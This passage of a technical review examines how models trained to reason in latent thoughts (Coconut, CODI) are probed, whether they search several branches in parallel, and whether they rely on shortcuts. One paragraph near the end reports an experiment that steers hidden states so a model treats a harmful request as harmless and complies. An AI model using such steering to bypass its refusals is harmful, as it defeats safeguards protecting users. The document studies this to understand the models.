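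The order of averaging and normalising also affects the result. Suppose one puzzle has a total entity probability of 0.8, all on the correct next node, and another has 0.001, all on a wrong neighbour. Normalising before averaging gives the barely detectable preference as much weight as the strong one, so the correct node and the wrong neighbour each get 50 per cent. Averaging the raw probabilities and then normalising gives the correct node 99.9 per cent.

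### Training a probe instead

All these methods read the model through its own embeddings or its own output, without fitting anything to the hidden states. The more common kind of probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a hidden state. Alain and Bengio introduced a simple version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe computes

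softmax(A h + b)

and training adjusts only A and b, leaving the network itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio found that the classes a network had to distinguish became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

The logit lens has the same form, but uses the output matrix in place of a trained A. A trained probe can therefore learn directions outside token space that the lens misses. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) tested questions such as who is the instructor of the teacher of a given person, using trained probes at each layer and position to identify the intermediate people in the chain. There were 100 possible people at each step, so random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. A lens score has no such obvious baseline. The probes could recover all four intermediate people consistently only at the last position before the answer, with earlier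 steps in shallower layers and later steps in deeper ones. The entities at that position were successive steps in one chain, not alternatives.

The risk is that the probe learns to solve the task itself. A hidden state in a ProsQA puzzle may contain information about many arrows, and a powerful enough probe could combine them to work out which nodes are reachable, even if the model never did so. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could learn them only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus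 accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one is almost as good at learning meaningless tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

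*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls, but objects to this control task because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text and has only one tag in the task. The best strategy for the control task is then pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor imitation of language.

Probes for reasoning steps need a different control, because a probe might learn only where in the chain a hidden state comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of thought will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so position alone is informative. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn from position alone. Another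 shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had learned more than position. Trained probes on Coconut would need similar controls, since the depth of the correct node rises with each latent thought.

The lens-based probes cannot learn the task from examples. But Hao and colleagues' probe has a related weakness. Its decoder is GPT-2 itself, which was already trained on these puzzles, so it may compute the next step that the researchers are trying to read from the hidden state.

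Even a selective probe shows only that a hidden state contains information, not that the model uses it to produce its answer. Aswal and colleagues make this distinction, drawing on Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a hidden state favoured "Stevie", then altered the state to raise that score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in about 60 per cent of cases, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger LLaMA-2 models were clearly better at identifying the bridge entity, but hardly any better at using it.

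## What do entity-level probes find in models trained to reason in latent thoughts?

The first probes of latent thoughts seemed to show a parallel search, which Hao and colleagues reported in fine-tuned GPT-2 and Zhu and colleagues reported in small models trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues probed both kinds of model with the same method and found signs of superposition only in the models trained from scratch, mainly in the shallow ones.

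### A search tree in fine-tuned GPT-2

In the puzzle about Alex, the model ranked lempus highest after the first latent thought and rorpus highest after the second. Rorpus follows from grimpus, one of the three alternatives to lempus, so Hao and colleagues concluded that the model had kept grimpus as a candidate while ranking lempus first. But the model can still attend to the question during each probe, so the second result could also be an estimate that doesn't depend on what the first thought contained.

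The pattern held across the test set. The total probabilities of the top one, two and three candidates differed clearly after the first thought and less after the second. Hao and colleagues interpret this as broad exploration that narrows as the model becomes more certain, but they plotted these curves only for Coconut. A model that reasons in written tokens can also be unsure which of several possible steps to write, so the gaps alone do not distinguish Coconut from such a model.

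They also tested an explanation of why delaying a choice should help, which is that the model can judge a node more easily when it is close to a leaf, a node with no outgoing arrows. In the Rex puzzle, zug is a leaf and not one of the two options, so the model can rule it out at once, whereas judging dax requires looking further ahead. The probe readings fitted this explanation. Near the leaves, nodes that led to the answer had high probabilities and the others had low ones, while further away the two groups were harder to tell apart. The paper defines distance as the shortest route to a leaf in some places and the longest in others. For dax, these are one arrow (to zug) and two (to blicket).

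A forward search would produce this pattern, but so would working backwards from the two options named in the question. A node one arrow away from one of those options is easy to identify without searching through earlier thoughts.

### Node scores in a two-layer model

Zhu and colleagues trained their two-layer models on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. The models solved nearly all of them using latent thoughts. A two-layer model trained on written chains of thought solved about 75 per cent, and a 12-layer one solved 83 per cent. Guessing would solve 50 per cent.

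These are the mean inner products between the latent thoughts and the node embeddings, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds:

| Group | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

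The three runs agreed closely. As the theory predicts, reachable nodes score higher than unreachable ones at every step. The theoretical construction gives all reachable nodes the same weight, but the trained models give less weight to nodes visited earlier and more to nodes that lead to the answer.

The frontier mean includes the optimal nodes, so it understates how far the scores of the other frontier nodes fall. In a puzzle with four frontier nodes at each step, one of them optimal, means like those in the table would give the other three an average score of 4.7 after the first thought, then 1.8, 0.7 and −0.1. If the scores served as logits, the optimal node would be about 6 times as probable as each of the others after the first thought, 20 times after the second and 190 times after the third. Real puzzles differ in how many frontier nodes they have, so these figures only illustrate the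 trend from a blend of nodes to something close to a single node.

That isn't necessarily evidence against a parallel search, which should end with one answer. In a four-step puzzle, the optimal node at the fourth thought is the answer. The result at the second thought is harder to reconcile with a parallel search, because the search is still under way and the competing nodes are already much weaker.

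Zhu and colleagues also measured how much attention each arrow received in the second layer, summed over all eight heads, while the model was producing a thought. The model would use this attention to look up the next nodes, so it bears on whether later steps use a blend. For the first thought, arrows leaving a reached node received 2.12 on average and other arrows 0.04. For the fourth, arrows from the frontier received 0.61, those on the way to the answer 2.23 and those from unreached nodes 0.12. The model therefore attends to several branches early on and concentrates on the right one by the end, although attention to frontier arrows varied a lot (standard deviation 0.95).

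The training data always show the correct path, but this cannot fully explain the model's preference for optimal nodes. Zhu and colleagues, who initially suggested this explanation, tested it by training a variant called Coconut-BFS to predict a random frontier node at each stage. The variant also reached near-perfect accuracy, and its thoughts had similar scores, including the preference for optimal nodes. The preference may arise because training on the final answer teaches the model which branches are worth following.

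### The answer comes first in fine-tuned GPT-2

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with the original Coconut method and decoded the latent thoughts directly. On five-step puzzles, the target had the largest share of the entity probability at every step, starting from step 0. In the GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning chains, the correct next node had the largest share in the early steps, and the target overtook it only at the last step.

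The two groups coincide at the last step, so the contrast lies in the earlier steps, where the written-reasoning model favours nodes like dax and wug while Coconut already favours blicket. The difference is too large to be explained by the unequal samples, and it also appears in three- and four-step puzzles. But splitting the written-reasoning model's 50 puzzles by length leaves few puzzles for each plot, and the GPT-2 results come from a single training run.

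These readings seem to contradict those of Hao and colleagues, who used the same base model and puzzles, but their probe makes the model write the next step instead of decoding the latent thought itself. A latent thought could already contain the answer, blicket, even if the model splits its probability between wug and zug when made to write a step. If so, the search tree describes how the model would continue in text, and the answer was present before the model wrote the first step.

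Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take this as evidence of a shortcut in which the model copies an early answer from thought to thought. The probe shows that the answer appears early, but it doesn't show how the model found it or whether the copies have any effect.

### Seventeen exceptions

In 17 of 500 test puzzles (3.4 per cent), fine-tuned GPT-2 answered correctly with its latent thoughts and incorrectly without them. If the model searches at all, it should do so on these puzzles. The readings do look different, with about 70 per cent of the entity probability on the "other" group and only 25 to 35 per cent on the target. However, the written-reasoning model still went through the same puzzles one step at a time.

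Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the thoughts may matter in these few cases, where the model does not find the answer from the question alone. The target is weaker than usual but still stands out. If "other" contains 20 nodes, its 70 per cent averages 3.5 per cent per node, about a tenth of the target's share. The correct next node and its wrong neighbours get almost nothing.

This looks like a vague answer rather than a search, but the way the probe groups nodes leaves some doubt. If zug, the dead end in the Rex puzzle, had categories of its own, a parallel search would reach them one step after zug. The probe would count them as "other" because they do not follow from wug. The 70 per cent could therefore be noise, or it could be nodes that a search reached along the wrong branches. Dividing "other" into nodes that can and cannot be reached from the starting point would show which.

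The number of exceptions is also hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy on the 300 validation puzzles, which was 99.0 per cent both with and without latent thoughts. The model got three puzzles wrong with its thoughts, so removing the thoughts can have corrected at most three answers. Since accuracy did not change, removing them can have turned at most three correct answers wrong, or 1 per cent of the puzzles. A difference in how the two tests scored answers might explain the discrepancy.

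### ProntoQA

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the probe on ProntoQA, an older set of puzzles with fewer distracting branches. A typical question gives a list of facts about invented categories and asks whether a statement such as "Stella is not floral" is true or false. In fine-tuned Coconut, "other" had about 80 per cent of the entity probability at every step. The written-reasoning model again followed the chain and reached the target at the end.

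The 80 per cent share for "other" is roughly what a thought with no information about the entities would give. Hao and colleagues' example question contains 14 invented categories. If one is the correct next node, one a wrong neighbour and one the target, the remaining 11 count as "other" and would get 79 per cent of an even spread. This suggests that the thoughts favour no category, right or wrong.

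ProntoQA answers are either "True" or "False", so a second probe compared the probabilities of these two words. The correct word had about 93 per cent of their combined probability just before the latent thoughts began, but only about 60 per cent during them, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. Its share recovered once the thoughts ended.

The early 93 per cent fits the idea that the model works out the answer from the question, but the fall to 60 suggests that it doesn't then copy the answer through its thoughts in a form that the output matrix can decode. The later recovery could mean that the model fetches the answer from the earlier position or works it out again from the question. The model could also have carried the answer through the thoughts along directions that the logit lens misses. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think the thoughts do no useful intermediate work here, but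 the probe alone can't rule out this last possibility.

### Probing the models trained from scratch

The two-layer models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch gave very different readings. On four-step puzzles, the correct next node had the largest share of the probability at the intermediate steps, and its wrong neighbours had a substantial part of the rest. The probability moved forward through the graph with each thought, as it would in a breadth-first search that favours the right branch. This agrees with the node scores of Zhu and colleagues.

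The pattern persisted when the model learned to write out full chains before it was trained with latent thoughts. The readings were slightly more concentrated on the correct next node, but the neighbours' share did not fall. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that training on next-token prediction is not the only cause of superposition's collapse. Their evidence covers only next-token prediction on these puzzles, so GPT-2's pretraining on ordinary text could still have a different effect.

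Depth complicates the comparison. In an appendix, the paper shows readings for models of 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers on three-step puzzles. In the 2- and 4-layer models, the readings move from node to node. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the target appears early without this progression, much as in fine-tuned GPT-2. Yet the paper concludes that adding depth does not lead to shortcuts, even in models as large as GPT-2.

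GPT-2 has 12 layers, so comparing it with a two-layer model changes the depth as well as the pretraining. The 12-layer model trained from scratch in the appendix is the closer comparison. If it also shows the target early, pretraining isn't needed to explain the pattern. A deeper model can follow more arrows in a single pass, so it has less need for a blend of unfinished routes.

The deeper models also learned the task less well. Over three runs, average accuracy was 96.0 per cent with 2 layers and 96.9 with 4, but 83.4 with 8 and 71.7 with 12. The 12-layer model gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong, so an early target there may reflect a poor guess as much as a shortcut. Plotting right and wrong answers separately would help distinguish the two.

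### Entropy across the layers

The logit lens readings agree with these results. In fine-tuned GPT-2, entropy at the positions of latent thoughts was close to zero in every layer. In the written-reasoning model, entropy was high in the early layers and fell by layers 8 and 9. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, latent thoughts instead had higher entropy than written tokens.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues see early commitment to one token in the model that reasons in latent thoughts, and richer representations in the model that reasons in writing. The readings from GPT-2's lower layers are weaker evidence for this than they look. A latent thought is the last layer's output, already normalised and in the format that the output matrix decodes. If it is close to a single token when it leaves the last layer, it will still look that way when it enters the first. A word's embedding has not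 been through the last layer, so the high entropy in the early layers of the written-reasoning model may reflect this difference in format.

Low entropy also does not show which token has most of the probability. That token might not belong to any entity, and the normalised entity shares cannot rule this out because they exclude all other tokens. The raw probability of the target would settle this.

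The logit lens and the entity probe complement each other better for the model trained from scratch. Its latent thoughts are more spread out than its written tokens, and the entity probe finds much of that spread on nodes that could come next.

### How training could produce a blend

The training data show only one correct path per puzzle, so it is not obvious why a model would learn to represent any others. In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) give an explanation for a simplified two-layer transformer. They assume the first layer has already learned to put the two ends of each arrow in one place, and study how the second layer learns to use the arrows.

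A single number, μ, controls how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start from nodes it contains. Write λ_v for the weight of node v in the current thought, which is zero if v is absent. Its weight in the next thought is

β_v = λ_v + μ · Σ_{u→v} λ_u

where the sum covers every node u with an arrow to v. In the Rex puzzle, the first thought contains Rex and dax, each with weight 0.71. The next thought gives wug and zug a weight of 0.71μ each. If μ is zero, the search never moves forward. Any positive value adds both branches, because the rule contains nothing that could tell them apart.

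At each stage, training asks the new thought to predict the next node on the demonstrated path. Zhu and colleagues show that μ then changes in proportion to

d* − F(μ)

Here d* is the number of arrows from nodes in the current thought to the demonstrated next node. F(μ) is the average number of arrows from the current thought to each node, weighted by the probability the model currently gives that node. Training raises μ as long as the nodes the model predicts have, on average, fewer of these arrows than the demonstrated node.

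To see why μ stops growing, suppose that one such arrow leads to wug, the correct node, one to zug and two to a third category, while none lead to the sixteen other nodes. Raising μ increases wug's probability relative to the sixteen, but increases the third category's even more. If we ignore the extra weight of nodes already visited, wug's probability peaks at 0.10, when zug also has 0.10, the third category has 0.40 and each of the sixteen has 0.025. The average number of arrows per node, weighted by probability, is then 0.10 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.40 = 1, the same as for wug, so raising μ further would lower wug's probability.

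Zhu and colleagues prove that μ settles at a finite value whenever some node has more incoming arrows than the correct one. They argue that this limit produces superposition, since an unlimited μ would make the model commit to whichever node had the most arrows. But superposition doesn't always require the limit. In the Rex puzzle, no node has more than one incoming arrow from the first thought, so by the theorem μ grows forever, but wug and zug still get equal weight however large μ becomes.

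The theory therefore explains a spread over several branches, but not trained models' preference for optimal nodes. In the simplified model, two new nodes with the same number of incoming arrows always have the same probability, even if only one leads to the answer.

The final answer comes from adding two signals: each node's weight in the last thought and a fixed bonus for the two options named in the question. Blicket gets both, gorple gets only the bonus, and wug gets only the weight. Training must keep the two signals in proportion, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it does in their simplified setting.

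To check the theory, they trained a two-layer GPT-2-style model, which reached 96.2 per cent accuracy. They measured how much higher the attention logits were for arrows from the frontier than for other arrows, as a proxy for μ. This difference rose during the first stage and levelled off at around 60 after some 125 epochs. When they rewarded the model for predicting any reachable node, the difference kept rising to much higher values, as the theory predicts. After the second stage, the model also attended to the frontier when producing a third and fourth thought, although it had trained with at most two by then.

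These measurements support the predicted growth and levelling off of μ, but they do not show what the thoughts contain, because a model could attend strongly to all frontier arrows and still give most of its probability to one node. The evidence for a blend comes from the node scores and entity shares.

The analysis also suggests why the from-scratch models are much easier to read. Their training compares the decoded thought with the correct next node, so applying the output matrix to a thought should yield a node, or several nodes with the probability spread among them when the correct branch is still uncertain. Fine-tuned GPT-2 isn't trained with this comparison, and its loss includes the final answer at every stage, which rewards computing the answer early. The two kinds of model might therefore give different readings even if pretraining had no effect.

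### Can pretrained models learn it?

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) presents Latent-SFT, a training method meant to produce superposition in language models. It defines each latent token as a blend within the model's vocabulary space, which keeps the token close to the kind of vector the model already handles. On six maths benchmarks, Latent-SFT did better than fine-tuning on written reasoning, and its latent steps had higher entropy than written ones. The paper concludes from further analysis that the latent chain combines several chains of reasoning instead of compressing one.

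Higher entropy only weakly supports that conclusion, because a method that defines its latent tokens as blends will tend to produce spread-out distributions. The spread may also cover two ways of writing the same step, like the brackets in Soft Thinking. Better accuracy doesn't show that a model follows several chains at once, since a method can improve results in other ways. An entity-level probe would need a list of rival steps for each problem, which most maths problems lack but ProsQA provides. Training the same kind of model on ProsQA would allow a direct comparison with the readings above.

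Other support for parallel exploration is theoretical. Xu and Sato (2025) prove in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that latent reasoning allows more efficient parallel computation than written reasoning, while written reasoning has an advantage in approximate counting and sampling because it can draw tokens at random. They also cite Gozeten and colleagues (2025) and the two-layer construction for the claim that Coconut can explore several traces at once. Showing that an architecture can express parallel search does not establish that a pretrained model will learn it. Fine-tuned GPT-2 had the necessary architecture, but its decoded thoughts showed no sign of such a search.

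## Does the model need its latent thoughts, or has it found a shortcut?

A probe can show that a latent thought favours blicket, or is divided between wug and zug, but not whether the model's answer depends on that thought. The removal test checks whether a trained model's answers change when it runs without its latent thoughts. If they don't, the model can solve the puzzles without the thoughts, and nothing a probe finds in them can explain its accuracy.

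A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. A model that has always had six latent thoughts between the question and the answer may fail without them only because the input is unfamiliar. An unchanged score is more informative because accuracy holds despite the unfamiliar input. It shows that the model can do without its latent thoughts, but the model may still use them when they are present.

### Fine-tuned GPT-2 without its thoughts

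In the first version of their paper, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave fine-tuned GPT-2 only the question and let it write the answer by greedy decoding. Its accuracy on ProsQA fell from 99.0 to 96.6 per cent. In the revised version, its accuracy stayed at 99.0 per cent, and none of the fine-tuned models lost more than 1.0 percentage point.

The revised test compares the probabilities of the two candidate answers instead of letting the model write freely. Free decoding requires the model to favour the right option and write it in the expected form. Without its latent thoughts, GPT-2 might revert to its early training and start writing out a reasoning step. Free decoding could count this as wrong even if the model gave blicket a much higher probability than gorple. It could also count an answer as correct when the model reached it by reasoning in words. Comparing the two probabilities avoids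 both problems, but it counts even a slight preference for the right option as correct, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

The first version attributed the 2.4 lost points to an "echo chamber", in which repeated thoughts strengthen an initially weak preference for the right answer. The new scores make this effect less important, because in almost every puzzle the right option was already ahead without any thoughts.

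The change in scoring may also explain the 17 puzzles that GPT-2 answered correctly only with its thoughts. They make up 3.4 per cent of the test puzzles, the same as the share of wrong answers in the first version's removal test, so they were probably identified by free decoding. In some of them, the model may have preferred the right option but failed to write it.

### Stopping early and averaging the thoughts

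In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with six latent thoughts. They then cut the thoughts short by inserting the end marker after zero to five of them, and compared each answer with the model's answer after all six, whether or not the six-thought answer was correct.

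Suppose that a model answers gorple with no thoughts, blicket with one, gorple with two, and blicket with three or more. Its first match comes after one thought and its stable match after three, or 50 per cent of the reasoning. For models that reason in writing, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut off whole written steps instead. The average shares needed for a stable match, in per cent, were:

| | ProsQA | ProntoQA |
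|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 97.7 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama, written reasoning | 74.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama, Coconut | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, CODI | 0.7 | 0.7 |

This test is stricter than comparing accuracies, which could stay the same if removing the thoughts corrected as many answers as it made wrong. For GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, the standard deviation was also 0.0, so the answer changed in none of the 500 test puzzles. The probability of the final answer averaged close to 1 however many thoughts the models had, which leaves little room for an echo chamber.

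In a second test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the six positions but replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, computed over the validation puzzles. The average is the same for every puzzle, so it carries no information about Rex or wugs. The model still has as many positions as in training, and its upper layers can still use them to gather information from the question. Accuracy on ProsQA and ProntoQA changed by between −0.1 and +0.2 points across both base models and both training methods. The same replacement reduced accuracy considerably on arithmetic problems, so the test can detect thoughts that matter.

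Dilgren and Wiegreffe also use their result to reinterpret the probe readings of Hao and colleagues. They argue that the candidate with the highest probability after the first thought was the model's final answer. This does not fit the candidates that Hao and colleagues scored after one thought, which were one arrow from the start, while the answer to a ProsQA puzzle is at least three arrows away. The removal test shows that the model does not need a search through its thoughts, but it does not explain the probabilities of the next written steps.

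### Where the extra accuracy comes from

In experiments by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Coconut scored 98.0 per cent on ProsQA, while a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately scored 76.0 per cent. But the Coconut model had also seen the correct reasoning steps during training, and it trained for 50 epochs instead of 25. These differences could explain the gap even if the model doesn't need its latent thoughts.

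To separate the effect of training from the effect of the thoughts, they trained models that can answer in three modes: immediately, after written reasoning or after latent thoughts. A marker in the prompt selects the mode. The training loss adds up the losses for the three modes with equal weights (the CODI version also has its usual distillation term), so all three modes share the same weights and the same data. This gives a matched control for the use of latent thoughts. Accuracy on ProsQA, in per cent, was:

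| | Separate models: direct | Separate models: latent | One model: direct | One model: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 76.0 | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 76.0 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama, Coconut | 87.8 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Llama, CODI | 87.8 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 96.4 |

The advantage of latent thoughts almost disappears, and on ProntoQA the two modes also differ by at most 0.3 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the gains probably come from the training rather than the extra computation at test time.

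One weakness of this experiment is that part of the loss rewards answering immediately. The model therefore has to learn a solution that needs no thoughts, and it can then use that solution in latent mode. A model trained only on latent thoughts might have learned a different solution. The early-stopping test mostly addresses this concern, because the ordinary Coconut models also gave the same answers without their thoughts.

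Training on the correct steps isn't enough to explain the gain either. The GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning had those steps too, but scored 74.2 per cent, while the three-mode Coconut model scored 88.2 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. Combining written steps with answers preceded by fewer steps, or none, seems to help the model learn the task.

### Swapping thoughts between questions

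Zhang, Tang and colleagues (not the group that developed Soft Thinking) tested larger models in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025). They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, using either five latent thoughts or written reasoning. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and paired each question with the reasoning the model had produced for a different one.

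The swap reduced accuracy by 19 to 50 points with written reasoning, but changed it by at most 3.4 points with latent thoughts. LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9 to 61.0 per cent, although 17.9 per cent of its answers changed. The latent thoughts therefore influenced some answers, but a question's own thoughts were no more useful than those from another question.

That is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears, because the models had learned to use latent thoughts only on ProntoQA. There was no reason to expect their thoughts to contain anything useful about history or medicine. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, since a written solution to another question may name an answer that the model then copies.

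Zhang and colleagues also changed the hidden states along directions that a trained probe associated with a concept. In one experiment, they tried to make the model treat a harmful request as harmless and comply. GPT-4o judged whether the intervention worked. In LLaMA 3 8B, it worked in 50 per cent of cases when applied to written reasoning and 5 per cent when applied to latent thoughts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were much closer, at 11.9 and 9.6 per cent. This tests whether latent thoughts influence the tone or safety of an answer, which is quite different from testing whether they carry the steps of a puzzle.

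In the last experiments, the researchers gave LLaMA 3 8B a shortcut to learn. They altered the MMLU training questions so that option C was correct about 75 per cent of the time, but kept the correct answers evenly distributed in the test. After Coconut training, about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30 per cent after training on unaltered questions. For HotpotQA, which has open questions that require several facts, they added a passage about the correct answer to each training example. The trained model was almost always right when a test question came with such a passage, but scored 13 per cent without one and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer.

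Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut encourages shortcuts. But they do not report training a model on the same biased data with written reasoning, and any model might learn to choose C if C is usually right. On HotpotQA, errors caused by misleading passages rose from 20 per cent after the first epoch, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100 per cent from the second, when training with latent thoughts began. By then, the model also had twice as much training on the biased data. The results show that Coconut training does not prevent shortcuts, but they do not show that it causes them.

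### Solving ProsQA from the question alone

A model that answers without thoughts may still have searched the graph while processing the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. GPT-2 may have enough layers for this. In the two-layer construction of Zhu and colleagues, only the second layer follows arrows. A deeper model could do the first layer's work once and then follow one step per layer. The longest ProsQA puzzles take six steps, which would require about seven layers, and GPT-2 has 12. This estimate doesn't account for noise or show that training would find such a solution.

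Changing the puzzle can show whether the model is doing a search of this kind or using a simpler cue. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) altered one link in each puzzle to make the other option correct. In the Rex puzzle, for example, "every wug is a blicket" could become "every wug is a gorple". They used a breadth-first search program to check that the new answer was reachable and the old one no longer was. One change was enough for 405 of the 500 test puzzles, and the rest had alternative routes that one change could not block.

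When a puzzle is altered to have a new answer, a model that searches the graph should change its answer, whether it searches in its thoughts or while reading the question. Jin and colleagues measured how often models did this on puzzles they had originally answered correctly. The GPT-2 model with written reasoning changed to the new answer in 72.5 per cent of cases, Coconut in 16.6 per cent, CODI in 3.8 per cent and the direct-answer model in 0.3 per cent. Coconut had the highest accuracy of the four on the unaltered puzzles.

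On 345 puzzles, Jin and colleagues compared changes that altered the answer with changes that left it the same. Near the end of training, Coconut answered 96.8 per cent correctly when the answer stayed the same but only 20.9 per cent when it changed, because it usually kept choosing the old answer. General confusion cannot explain the result, since a model that had lost track of the graph would have guessed and scored about 50 per cent when the answer changed.

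So Coconut probably relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't require finding the full route. It may work by elimination, though none of these studies tests this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's example puzzle about Tom includes a second individual, Sally, and most of its links connect categories within Tom's group or within Sally's. If the wrong option usually belongs to the other individual's group, a model can reject it on that basis and choose the remaining one without finding a route from Tom to the answer. The change gives the wrong option a link from Tom's group but may leave its links to Sally's, so a model that works by elimination would still reject it. Puzzles in which both options descend from both individuals, except for one deciding link, would test this explanation.

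### How reliance fades during training

Jin and colleagues also tracked the models during training. Between epochs 11 and 20, as latent thoughts replaced the second and third written steps, Coconut's accuracy on unaltered puzzles rose from 72.8 to 90.6 per cent, while the share of correct answers that followed a changed link fell from 69.5 to 28.3 per cent. The same drop occurred in two further training runs, and in the Llama version of Coconut the share fell by 42.3 points at these stages. CODI used six latent thoughts from the start and hardly ever responded to the changes at any point in training.

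At epoch 15, however, Coconut still had only two latent thoughts and wrote out the remaining steps. Those written steps may explain its early responsiveness, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model once searched in its latent thoughts and later stopped.

To measure how much the thoughts mattered, Jin and colleagues replaced them with random noise of the same length. Between epochs 15 and 16, the model stopped responding to the changed link in one group of 68 puzzles. On the altered versions of these puzzles, the noise reduced the odds of the model's chosen answer over the other option by a factor of about 5.5 at epoch 15, 1.8 at epoch 16 and 1.2 at epoch 48 (medians, converted from log-probabilities). The effect also faded, from a factor of 6.9 to 1.1, in 41 puzzles where the model still followed the changed link at epoch 48. Even where the model responded correctly, it was no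 longer relying much on the particular contents of its thoughts.

The result can depend on what replaces the latent thoughts. In the Llama version of CODI, replacing them with noise changed 1.4 per cent of the final answers, replacing them with their averages changed 0.4 per cent, and replacing them with zeros changed 36.9 per cent. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model receives in training, so the large effect probably reflects the strange input more than the loss of useful information.

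Reliance on latent thoughts doesn't fade on every task. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on school maths problems in two formats, two-way choice and numeric answer. Sensitivity to noise fell during training on the two-way choices, as it did on ProsQA, but rose on the numeric answers. A model can sometimes rule out one of two options without working out the right answer, which may make shortcuts easier to find.

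They also tested whether the training schedule causes the loss of responsiveness. When they delayed the move to fully latent reasoning, the drop came later too. Training the model to predict the replaced steps from its latent thoughts made it more responsive in the later stages. The from-scratch models get this kind of training from the beginning, which is another reason to doubt that pretraining alone explains why fine-tuned GPT-2 behaves differently.

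### From-scratch models do need their thoughts

In the two-layer model that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch, removing the latent thoughts reduced accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. They take this to confirm that the model uses the superposition they had found with their probe.

The score of 13.8 per cent probably means that the model could name any of its 40 symbols and often named neither of the two options. Guessing between the two would score 50 per cent, and a model forced to choose one could hardly be wrong 86 per cent of the time without information about which is right. This is an inference, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues do not say how they scored these models. It fits their finding that some very narrow models scored below 50 per cent even with their thoughts.

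Removing the thoughts may change which step the model predicts, because training ties the number of thoughts to that step. With no thoughts, the model may act as if it were at the start of the route and answer "dax" when the question calls for "blicket". The low score would then reflect confusion about the step as well as any loss of information about the graph.

Scoring only the two options, as in the revised test of GPT-2, would separate these effects. If the two-layer model could then only guess, its accuracy would fall by 44.5 points instead of 80.7. That would still be strong evidence that it needs its thoughts, and two layers are plausibly too few to follow three or four links in one pass. Replacing the thoughts with averages would also be a useful check, because it would keep the right number of positions.

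Even if removing the latent thoughts reduced forced-choice accuracy to 50 per cent, this would not show that the thoughts hold several candidates, because a model that carried one node at a time would also fail without them.

### Depth and width

The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happens when from-scratch models have more layers. The first version blames shortcuts on excess capacity. In its main table, the 12-layer model scored 61.6 per cent with thoughts and 63.0 without. The main text of the revised version concludes that depth does not induce a shortcut. But its appendix gives these averages over three training runs, with standard deviations:

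| Layers | With thoughts (%) | Without thoughts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 | 65.1 ± 9.0 |
| 4 | 96.9 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 25.0 | 63.7 ± 23.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 67.9 ± 5.5 | 15.4 ± 3.1 |
| 12 | 71.7 ± 8.8 | 54.4 ± 23.4 | 17.3 ± 26.8 |

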